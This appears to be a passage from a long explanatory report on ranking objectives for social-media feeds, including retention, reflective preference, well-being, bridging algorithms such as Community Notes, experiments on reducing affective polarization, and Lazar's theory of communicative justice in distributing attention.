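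However, the results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They estimated how value affects clicking and opening by comparing notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, and they assumed that users valued none of the random ones. They added the link in the table after the earlier results looked wrong, so the plausibility of the final numbers is weak evidence that the model is right. They did not compare the model's estimates with survey answers, though they recommend doing so. The high score for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later evidence from X that angry replies brought people more posts they disliked.

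Using "See less often" as the anchor also limits what "value" can mean, because someone who never presses it on any tweet may still regret an evening spent on the feed. But ranking with negative signals seems to improve satisfaction with posts, even when those signals are rare. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, yet when the company used such feedback in ranking in 2022, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3 per cent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

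### Whether people come back

Opening an app usually takes more deliberate thought than watching the next video, so return visits may be better evidence than time spent of what users want on reflection. Companies also have a commercial reason to care about retention, so it is probably the easiest of the four objectives for them to adopt.

Optimising for the user's own good can favour different choices from optimising for short-term engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users had a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, this group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A platform might even gain from suggesting that people take breaks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines with long use, so a well-timed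 break can increase their long-term engagement.

But people return for many reasons. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from what they call utility, meaning the value that a person's reflective self gets from a session. They assume that both make another visit more likely, but that the effect of impulse fades faster:

rate of visits = base rate + the sum, over all past visits, of (a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁s) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂s))

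Here s is the time since a past visit, a₁ is how many further visits the impulsive appeal of that session prompts on average, and b₁ is how quickly that effect fades. The numbers a₂ and b₂ are the same quantities for utility. In most of the researchers' simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal and s is in days, the impulsive effect starts four times as large as the utility effect, but is a fifth as large as the utility effect after one day and a hundredth as large after two.

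The software compares what each session contained with when the person came back. If celebrity gossip leads only to another visit the same evening, while cookery lessons also lead to visits days later, the model assigns more utility to the lessons. The platform can then rank posts by utility alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects if they fade at different speeds, sessions are varied, and the content of a session does not depend on when the person visited before. Recommender systems often break the last condition because they use past visits to choose what to show.

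Agarwal's team tested the method only on simulated data. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest possible score, while ranking by a mixture of impulse and utility scored little more than half as much when impulse and utility diverged even slightly. But one test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, and someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. A platform could pool the records of similar people, but it would learn what the group values rather than what each member values.

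Retention may also reward habit. Jamal returns to the market rumours because he is anxious about missing one, and other people return because their friends use no other app. The model leaves out long-term addiction. It separates the effects of habit and utility only by how long they last, so it would count a lasting habit as utility. The researchers reply that earlier studies found utility and retention tend to rise together, so return visits should, on average, be a better guide to utility than engagement.

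### What people would want on reflection

People reveal more about their reflective preferences when they can decide in advance. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. With no incentive, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Such limits are good evidence of how long people want to spend on their phones, but they don't help a platform choose between posts.

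In March 2025 a working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, based a set of proposals on reflective preference. The group's report, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), defines long-term user value as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". The group wants platforms to rely more on signals that take thought and effort, such as a saved post or a survey answer, and less on quick likes. It acknowledges that the distinction is imperfect, since a long comment can be an impulsive rant.

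Under the proposals, platforms would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. If a platform knew too little about what benefits minors, it would have to give them a feed without personalisation. The group recommends making long-term value the default for everyone outside the United States. Platforms would also have to publish their ranking weights and measures of long-term value, and withhold design changes from some users for at least twelve months to measure the effects. Independent auditors would check those experiments.

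The year-long comparisons would help correct for short tests, since companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Facebook's experiment with low-quality posts gave opposite results after a month and after two years. However, the core proposals require platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value but do not prescribe a measure. Moehring and colleagues also list long-term retention among the clear signals of what users want, so a company might comply by using a measure that rewards habit.

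Brown also argues that reflective preference matters because filtering affects whether people can be their authentic selves. For him, authenticity partly means acting on desires that one wants to have, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter falls short in this respect. Authenticity also requires self-understanding, because people can't follow their deeper desires without knowing what they are.

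Brown argues that current feeds work against the first part of authenticity because they infer desires from behaviour, and so will often serve desires that their users disown. This is a strong argument against ranking by engagement, but a weaker one against recommender systems in general, since a platform can also ask people what they want, as Brown recommends.

He is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If she had received only what she asked for, she might never have considered the question. This complicates reflective endorsement as an objective, because people form some of their considered preferences in response to things they did not request, and a platform that served only their existing preferences would give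 them few chances to do so.

A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must behave like one, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain which similarities between users led to a recommendation, though he concedes that engineers cannot yet do this well for the most complex systems. His cases show that feeds can help or hinder self-knowledge, but not how often they do either.

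### Well-being and the platform as judge

Well-being is the hardest of the four objectives to put into a ranking score. A survey about someone's life doesn't produce ratings of individual posts, so engineers have no obvious data for training a predictor. They can instead compare the well-being of people who have different feeds and keep the feed whose users do better, or choose a narrower measure, such as unwanted contact from strangers, and rank posts to reduce it.

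Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically alter broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a platform needs survey answers from about 6,300 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000 in each, which would be impractical for every small change to a ranking weight. Well-being also depends on sleep, money, health and family, which can easily hide a feed's effect. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but general well-being did not change.

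A feed with a small average effect can still harm some users. An average change of 1 per cent could be a change of 10 per cent for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Narrow aims are easier to achieve than broad ones. One platform at the workshop had found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult.

If a platform did learn to measure well-being, it would become the judge of a good life. The objection that this is paternalistic is strongest when the platform overrides what people would still want after reflection. A company that hid market news from Jamal because it thought banking was bad for him would be imposing its own view of what is good. It might also be wrong about the effects, just as someone who expected hiding toxic posts to relieve anxiety and depression would have been wrong. To protect vulnerable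 people, a platform would also first have to identify them. Stray and colleagues point out that respecting privacy may mean not inferring that a user has a disease, even when early information could help.

Paternalism is easier to defend for children, since adults already make many decisions for them, and for harms that people report and want to avoid. For example, a platform can reduce messages from strangers without deciding what makes a good life. Reflective endorsement also answers part of the objection to paternalism, because it takes the user's own aims as the standard. But the platform still has to estimate those aims, and it has a financial interest in concluding that people want to stay on it.

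### People who never see the feed

None of these objectives directly accounts for people who do not use the platform. Suppose people in a town share secretly filmed clips of a shopkeeper's stammer. They rate the clips highly, return for more and see nothing wrong with them on reflection, and their own moods and friendships do not suffer. The feed would do well on all four measures, even though the shopkeeper, who has never opened the app, loses customers and becomes afraid to speak to those who still come.

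Stray and colleagues include non-users among the people whose values should count in designing a recommender system, and warn that society may suffer if designers attend only to individual well-being. YouTube already puts other concerns ahead of user satisfaction in some cases. It accepts that some viewers are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but does not want to recommend them, citing its responsibility to society. With its "good for the world" question, Facebook at least invites users to consider others when they judge a post. But only users see the question, so the shopkeeper could not answer it.

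## Ranking for approval across political divides and for less hostility

A feed might satisfy all its users and still lead the supporters of rival parties to dislike each other more. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Political scientists often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates her own side 75 and the other side 30 has a gap of 45 degrees.

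Designers have tried two main ways of ranking posts to narrow this gap. One, called bridging, ranks a post higher when it gets approval from people in groups that usually disagree. The other ranks a post lower when it expresses hostility, regardless of who approves of it.

### What counts as bridging

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the goal as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which allows for cooperation and useful conflict. They call a recommender system bridging to the extent that it actually increases this understanding and trust. The same system could be bridging or polarizing depending on a single weight.

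Nobody can observe how much trust a post creates between two groups, so engineers need a proxy. Ovadya and Thorburn find "diverse approval" particularly promising, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. Bridging in a feed usually means ranking by this proxy.

Bridging differs from showing people a wider range of views. A bridging rule shows a conservative a progressive post because conservatives tend to like it, not because a progressive wrote it. Filling his feed with progressive posts adds variety but may only make him angrier. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that indiscriminate exposure to the other side can make relations worse.

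Bridging also differs from centrism, although Engadget's *X tests... centrism* used that word for an experiment in which X looked for posts that people with different perspectives like. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A conservative might admire a socialist's account of nursing his father through a long illness but reject his conclusions about health insurance. A proposal to compromise on abortion, by contrast, is centrist but might annoy both sides.

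Removing toxic posts is also a different goal, because toxicity is mostly a matter of tone. A toxicity filter might keep a polite essay that divides readers, such as one arguing that the other party's voters are too ignorant to be trusted to vote, and remove a profane complaint about airline fees that unites them.

### Scoring a post by its lowest approval

The simplest bridging algorithm estimates how much each group approves of a post and uses the lowest figure as the score:

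bridging score = the lower of (approval in group A, approval in group B)

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies this formula to Polis, a public consultation program in which people vote on one another's statements. Polis groups participants by how they vote, so it doesn't need their party affiliations.

Suppose people rate posts from 0 to 1. Post C is a clip of a progressive politician humiliating a conservative, and Post D reports on a bipartisan plan to repair a bridge. Four-fifths of the raters lean left.

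| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of all ratings | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Post D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Post C has the highest average rating because the left is larger and loves it. Post D easily comes first when posts are ranked by their lowest approval from either side, although nobody loves it. If the left's rating of Post C fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the post's bridging score would still be 0.1. An author can raise the score only by winning over the less friendly side, so each group has something close to a veto.

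Such a rule may not reward vagueness, even though a statement that means different things to different people could please them all. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged in four Polis consultations. Triviality is a more serious worry. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos would get plenty of diverse approval without improving political debate.

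### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which X uses to add context to posts that may mislead. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints have rated it helpful.

X's software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and uses a method called matrix factorization, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) sets out the standard model:

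predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term accounts for people who rate every note generously or strictly. The product of the viewpoints is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms, and it serves as the note's score. The software finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. People who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with opposite viewpoints.

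The method can be tried on Posts C and D by treating them as notes. Let the overall average be 0.2 and every rater term zero, and put left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1. The ratings then fit exactly if Post C has a note term of 0.35 and a viewpoint of −0.45, and Post D has a note term of 0.50 and a viewpoint of zero:

Post C, left: 0.2 + 0.35 + (−1 × −0.45) = 1.0

Post C, right: 0.2 + 0.35 + (1 × −0.45) = 0.1

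Post D, both sides: 0.2 + 0.50 + 0 = 0.7

Post D again scores higher, 0.50 to 0.35. The model attributes the left's enthusiasm for Post C to a shared viewpoint, so high ratings from another thousand left-leaning raters would not raise Post C's note term.

However, the two algorithms can rank posts differently. The note term reflects how a rater midway between the camps would judge the note, whereas the lowest-approval rule uses only the less friendly camp's rating. In Community Notes, great enthusiasm on one side can therefore partly make up for coolness on the other. If the right rated Post C at 0.5 instead of 0.1, its note term would rise to 0.55 and it would rank above Post D. Under the lowest-approval rule, it would still rank below Post D, by 0.5 to 0.7.

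The software also penalises large values, so that a handful of ratings does not shift its estimates too much. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty on rater and note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and to the note itself only when viewpoint does not explain them.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates the effect of this penalty. A note needs a score of at least 0.40, and the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. With n real ratings, Post D's note term of 0.50 shrinks to roughly 0.50 × n ÷ (n + 9), which reaches 0.40 when n is 36. Post C's would never reach 0.40, however many ratings it received. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the main model's other tests, 34 per cent needed only more ratings of the same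 quality.

The method also depends on honest raters. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proves that, given enough raters and notes, the software will recover the true note terms if ratings follow the model and people report what they really think. But some people organise to influence ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which had already earned "helpful" status, lost it after about a day. Other raters may have contributed to the change. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

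A partisan with few ratings looks neutral, because the penalty keeps a rater's estimated viewpoint near zero until there is enough evidence to move it. This is a problem because, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* points out, raters who look neutral have the most influence on a note's score.

X has tried to extend the idea from notes to ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that selected users would rate posts with some early likes, and that X would use their ratings to develop an open-source algorithm. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president in charge, said the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues". The main ranking weights that X released in August 2026 do not include approval across viewpoints.

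### Turning a social-science scale into a ranking rule

Software can assess a post's hostility from its text, so ranking against hostility requires no record of who approved of what. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) propose basing the ranking rule on a scale that social scientists already use to measure attitudes. They call such a rule a societal objective function.

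Their scale covers eight antidemocratic attitudes:

- dislike of the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have friends on the other side
- biased judgment of politicised facts

Social scientists designed the scale to measure people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues adapted it to posts by rating how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). The rating for dislike of the other party rose by one point for partisan name-calling and by another for emotion or exaggeration. The eight ratings sum to between 8 and 24, and the ranking rule puts the posts with the highest totals at the bottom of the feed.

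The researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook by hand. They then recruited 1,380 Americans who supported or leaned towards a party, and randomly assigned most of them to read 60 of the posts on a mock platform, which took about seven minutes on average. The others saw no feed. The table compares each group's dislike of the other party with that of people whose feed was ranked by engagement. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

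| What people saw | Difference in dislike, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Antidemocratic posts at the bottom | −5.0* |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | −4.5* |
| Antidemocratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 |
| Chronological feed | −4.8* |
| No feed | −8.1* |

The new ranking did better than engagement ranking but no better than a chronological feed, and people who saw no feed showed the least dislike. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ranking political posts by engagement than for this replacement. The balanced feed barely helped, which fits Ovadya and Thorburn's doubts about simply showing people both sides.

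None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. People spent about as long on the re-ranked feed as on the engagement feed and were at least as satisfied with it. People who saw warnings were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech.

Jia's team then gave their rating instructions to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Its totals correlated well with the human raters' totals, at 0.75. But its ratings of support for undemocratic practices agreed with the human ratings no better than chance. The human raters had found almost no posts that promoted such practices, so the totals depended mainly on other things, such as insults and distrust. In a second experiment, with 558 people, the feed that GPT-4 ranked lowered dislike by 5.5 degrees compared with the engagement feed.

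The experiment's design probably made these effects larger. Every post in the mock feed was political, whereas Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up about 2 per cent of what people see on Facebook and 6 per cent on Twitter. They also measured feelings right after participants had read the feed for a few minutes. An exploratory analysis suggested that the change came mostly from people with weak party loyalties.

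### Ten days on X

Several of the same researchers next tried the scale on real feeds. In the summer before the presidential election, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which the journal Science published in 2025 under another title. A browser extension sent each person's For You feed to a language model, which flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

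After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who then saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, typically five or six a day.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results were barely statistically significant. The first has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Still, the two experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if the posts had no effect.

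In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100 respectively. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, and three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the results cannot show whether the extra warmth lasted.

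### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues compared five ranking rules on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the rules or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. A panel of academics chose three of the rules from a competition, and the organisers added the other two. As in Piccardi's experiment, a browser extension changed the feeds.

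*Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores came from classifiers built by Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded this arm and the next. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for qualities such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. Both rules favored language that the designers associated with good conversations and did not measure whether people on both sides approved.

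*Diverse Approval* came closest to the lowest-approval rule. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. The software replaced political and social posts in the feed with ones that scored at least 3 with both, favoring those whose lower score was highest. The replacements had to be about public affairs, which excluded posts about things like puppies.

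*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted articles that matched each person's interests, drawn from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics. These articles made up to 15 per cent of the feed.

Across all five rules, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms when asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. In the table, changes in polarization and experience are in standard deviations, changes in use are in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

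| Rule | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
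| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Only two rules reduced polarization significantly on their own, and neither ranked posts by approval on both sides. *Diverse Approval*, which did rank posts that way, had the smallest estimated effect. This is a poor result for bridging in the strict sense, but it is not decisive, because the experiment was too small to tell the five rules apart. Its designers also had not systematically checked the language model's guesses about Republicans' and Democrats' opinions against those of real people. There is better evidence that lowering outrage or adding reliable news can slightly reduce polarization.

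The effect is small. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, compares this with the long-term rise in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so that 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of it. The thermometer result alone is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only the full index, which also includes how comfortable people are with friends from each party, is significant. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, and with that many, one could reach significance by chance.

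Part of the narrowing seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. This drop was estimated to be about as large as the rise in warmth towards the other side, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Piccardi's figure of 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other party, so the two results are less similar than they look.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Even *Add News* did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People did become slightly more trusting of others in general.

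The sample was not representative of the public. Participants had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a computer, and 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, which included keeping it for a week, and 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that any rule made people more likely to drop out, so attrition probably did not create the effect. But people who left may have differed from those who stayed for months, and the effect could have been different for them.

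The extension could not change feeds in the phone apps, where most people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that applied the same rules everywhere might see a larger change. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might change what they write if outrage no longer benefited them. These predictions are reasonable, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test them. Members of the team are building open-source recommender software that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose such feeds.

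### Justified anger and minority claims

Hostility is sometimes a fair response to what someone has done. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that even destructive conflict can drive social change, and that reducing it might slow needed reforms. They also report the view that some divides should not be bridged, such as the divide with a group that has no respect for human rights.

The formulas partly support this objection. Jigsaw's classifier defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who "seem to violate the author's ethical values or standards", whether or not they actually did. Jia's rules share this weakness, because emotion alone raises a post's score for dislike of the other party.

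*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* gives each positive quality a weight of 1/6 and moral outrage a weight of −1/18. Suppose a nurse writes a furious, true post about colleagues on her ward who died because their hospital had locked away its masks. If the post scores 0.9 for both personal story and moral outrage, it gains 0.15 and loses only 0.05. But Jigsaw's scores for outrage, scapegoating and alienation tend to rise together. If the post scores 0.9 on all three, it loses 0.15, which cancels the gain from personal story.

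Minority claims face a different obstacle under a rule based on approval. Imagine a small town with two parties, where Roma families post videos of the police searching their homes without warrants. Most supporters of both parties would rather not think about it and give the videos an approval score of 0.3. A post about the town fair gets 0.7 from each side and a joke about Roma being thieves gets 0.6, so both rank far above the videos. Ovadya and Thorburn note that prejudice against a disadvantaged minority can unite the left and the right.

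The engineers could count the Roma families as a third group. The joke would then drop to the bottom, because its lowest approval would be close to zero. But the videos would stay at 0.3, because the families' approval cannot raise a score set by the group that approves least. A lowest-approval rule can protect a minority from demeaning posts if the minority is counted as a group, but it does little to help the minority be heard.

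Defenders of bridging can reply that a platform need not rank by approval or tone alone. If bridging is one of several factors in the ranking, a post can still reach people because it is newsworthy or because they follow its author. Engagement ranking does not reliably help minorities either. It is unknown how much less protest people would see under these rules, because the experiments were designed to measure attitudes, emotions and use rather than whose posts lost readers. Stray's team could find out from the 196 million items it recorded participants seeing, but it had not yet analysed their text when it announced the results.

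### Which divides count

Someone has to choose the groups whose agreement matters, or choose a method for identifying them. *Diverse Approval* considers only Republicans and Democrats. A post about rent control that pleases tenants in both parties and angers landlords in both might count as bridging, although it divides the people it concerns most. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that bridging one divide may deepen another. They also consider it an open problem to distinguish serious divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.

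Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, so it doesn't have to name groups, but its main model places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) analysed about a million raters and found a second axis of disagreement. People with at least 50 ratings formed two fairly distinct camps on the first axis but were spread continuously along the second. A single line cannot fully represent people who agree on one axis and disagree on the other.

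*Two Fault Lines* also shows that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win approval from both sides, because people in both camps recognise a swindle. Notes about elections and Gaza often don't, because the camps disagree about what is misleading. The system therefore tends to show no notes on the subjects that divide people most, even when one side has the facts right. That caution may be sensible for a label that X attaches to someone else's post, but a feed that ranked everything this way would push down accurate reporting on a war because one camp disliked it.

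### Whether less dislike protects democracy

Researchers often justify these rules by the harm that hatred between parties might do to democracy, though people have many other reasons to want less of it. That harm is uncertain, because people may dislike the other party intensely and still accept its victories. Stray and colleagues cite work linking affective polarization to political intolerance, violence and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars have found limited evidence of a link to undemocratic norms or violence.

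The experiments partly support the sceptics. Jia's feeds made people less hostile but no more committed to democratic practices. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, polarization fell but support for partisan violence did not. This second result is weak evidence because the experiment could hardly have detected an effect as small as the one on polarization. Polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, while an estimated change in support for violence had to exceed about 0.035 to be statistically significant.

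Ovadya and Thorburn cite a large study of ways to strengthen democratic attitudes, in which one method reduced animosity between the parties but increased support for partisan violence. A platform that judged its feed by the feeling thermometer alone would have counted that as a success. A platform that aims to prevent violence or protect elections needs to measure attitudes toward violence and elections directly, in samples large enough to detect small changes.

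## Justice in the distribution of attention

A feed could satisfy its users and ease relations between political parties while a few accounts took nearly all the attention. In the imagined town where Roma families post videos of police searching their homes, a lowest-approval rule leaves the videos near the bottom of the feed. The families could object that this is unfair to them, regardless of its effect on polarization.

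In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, offers a theory that would support their complaint. He uses "communicative justice" to mean fairness in how platforms shape public communication and distribute attention. The essay began as a lecture at Stanford in January 2023. The Norwegian book catalogue bibliotekenes.no lists the book version, *The Algorithmic City*, for 11 February 2027, with four commentaries and Lazar's reply.

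### The argument from scarcity

Lazar's case rests on four premises:

1. Attention is scarce.
2. Platforms cannot avoid distributing it.
3. Distributing a scarce good among moral equals is a matter of justice.
4. Principles of free expression do not say how to distribute it.

He concludes that platforms need a theory of justice in communication as well as respect for free speech.

Lazar defines communication as requiring one person to express something and another to attend to it. Posting takes almost no effort, so speakers compete for attention. *The Law and Political Economy of Online Visibility* (Griffin, 2023) cites a doubt about this from Nick Seaver, who studies the makers of recommender systems. Seaver calls "information overload" partly a myth that helps engineers make sense of their work and suits their employers. Platforms do create some of the overload they manage. A user who follows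 forty friends might be able to read everything they post until the app adds posts from the rest of the network. But even without those added posts, strangers who want to reach her would have to compete for her limited time.

The second premise holds even for a platform that gives up personalised ranking. In a chronological feed, an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places as one that posts once, and a newcomer without followers gets none. Lazar compares platforms to an authority that designs the language a whole community speaks and can revise it at any time. Telling this authority not to intervene would make no sense, since people could not talk to one another without its choices, and it would share the blame for the language's faults.

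The third premise is too strong as it stands. Invitations to a birthday party are scarce and the possible guests are moral equals, but someone left out has no claim of justice against the host. Lazar adds that public communication is a cooperative practice. It requires people to coordinate and show restraint, and it produces benefits and burdens that they can share fairly or unfairly. That description fits a platform where a town debates its affairs much better than it fits a party or a model railway forum. Lazar allows for such differences, since he ties people's claims on a platform partly to its role in public life.

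Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, one of the four commentaries, suggests starting with the people subject to power and asking what options they need to avoid oppression, whereas Lazar starts with whoever holds power and asks what justifies it. She also counts it as an injustice when many people's uncoordinated actions leave a group powerless, even if nobody intends it. On her approach, the Roma families need not prove that an engineer meant to silence them.

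Lazar defends a strong right to free expression, grounded in each person's authority over their own body, thoughts and values. But many different rankings are compatible with this right. A platform that never removes the families' videos could show them to local journalists and the councillors who oversee the police, or it could put them last in every feed. The families are equally free to speak in both cases, but they have a much better chance of an answer in the first.

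Some theorists define free expression more broadly, to include a right to an audience or the audience's interest in accurate information. Lazar replies that these are concerns about communication rather than expression, since a lie misleads people only if they hear it. The dispute is partly over labels, because a theorist who kept the broader definition would still need to say how to divide attention.

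Lazar also considers the charge of "justice inflation", or using an urgent word for lesser concerns. He answers that "justice" can mean either a minimum below which no society may fall or an ideal that institutions may never reach, and that he means the ideal. This makes it less odd to call a badly ranked feed unjust. However, he also wants states to require platforms to pursue communicative justice and to fine them heavily if they fail. An ideal can guide law, as ideals of economic fairness guide taxation, but a fine requires a definite standard, which his theory does not yet supply for ranking.

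### What people gain from communication

A theory of justice has to specify which goods are to be distributed. Lazar thinks some goods of communication are valuable in themselves. People want others to acknowledge them, converse with them and treat them as equals. Many also want esteem, which Lazar thinks people show through sustained attention that requires some sacrifice. Everyone is owed acknowledgement but nobody is owed esteem, so a teenager whose songs reach only thirty people may be disappointed, but has not suffered an injustice merely because another singer reached a million.

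Communication also helps people get other things they value. They use it to learn from one another, coordinate plans, and find a community where they can work out who they are. Lazar mentions minority groups whose members found each other online after mass media had catered mainly to the median viewer. He also includes entertainment, partly because it raises its own questions of justice, such as who appears in it and how they are portrayed.

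These goods can conflict. An hour of comedy may entertain a town's residents more than an hour of reports on the local police, but teach them less. Lazar wants platforms to find measures for each good, track them and adjust the feed, but he proposes no measures or weights for trading one good against another. He expects people with different politics and ways of life to value the goods he lists, though they could still disagree about how much comedy to give up for reports on the police.

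### Civic robustness

Lazar's most distinctive good, civic robustness, belongs to a community as a whole. He calls a public sphere civically robust to the extent that it helps people form effective publics in response to those who govern them. A public here is a group that watches and criticises how someone uses power and prepares to act together. This idea of a public comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who asked in the 1920s how people affected by distant decisions could find one another.

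A public can form around any institution with governing power. Lazar's examples include states, universities and technology companies. He credits online communication with producing the "techlash" that helped bring new regulation of technology companies in the European Union. Civic robustness therefore differs from democracy. A well-run democracy with few disagreements might have little of it, while subjects of a benevolent monarch could have a lot. A public can also hold rulers to account, but it does not rule, because it has no power of its own to carry out decisions.

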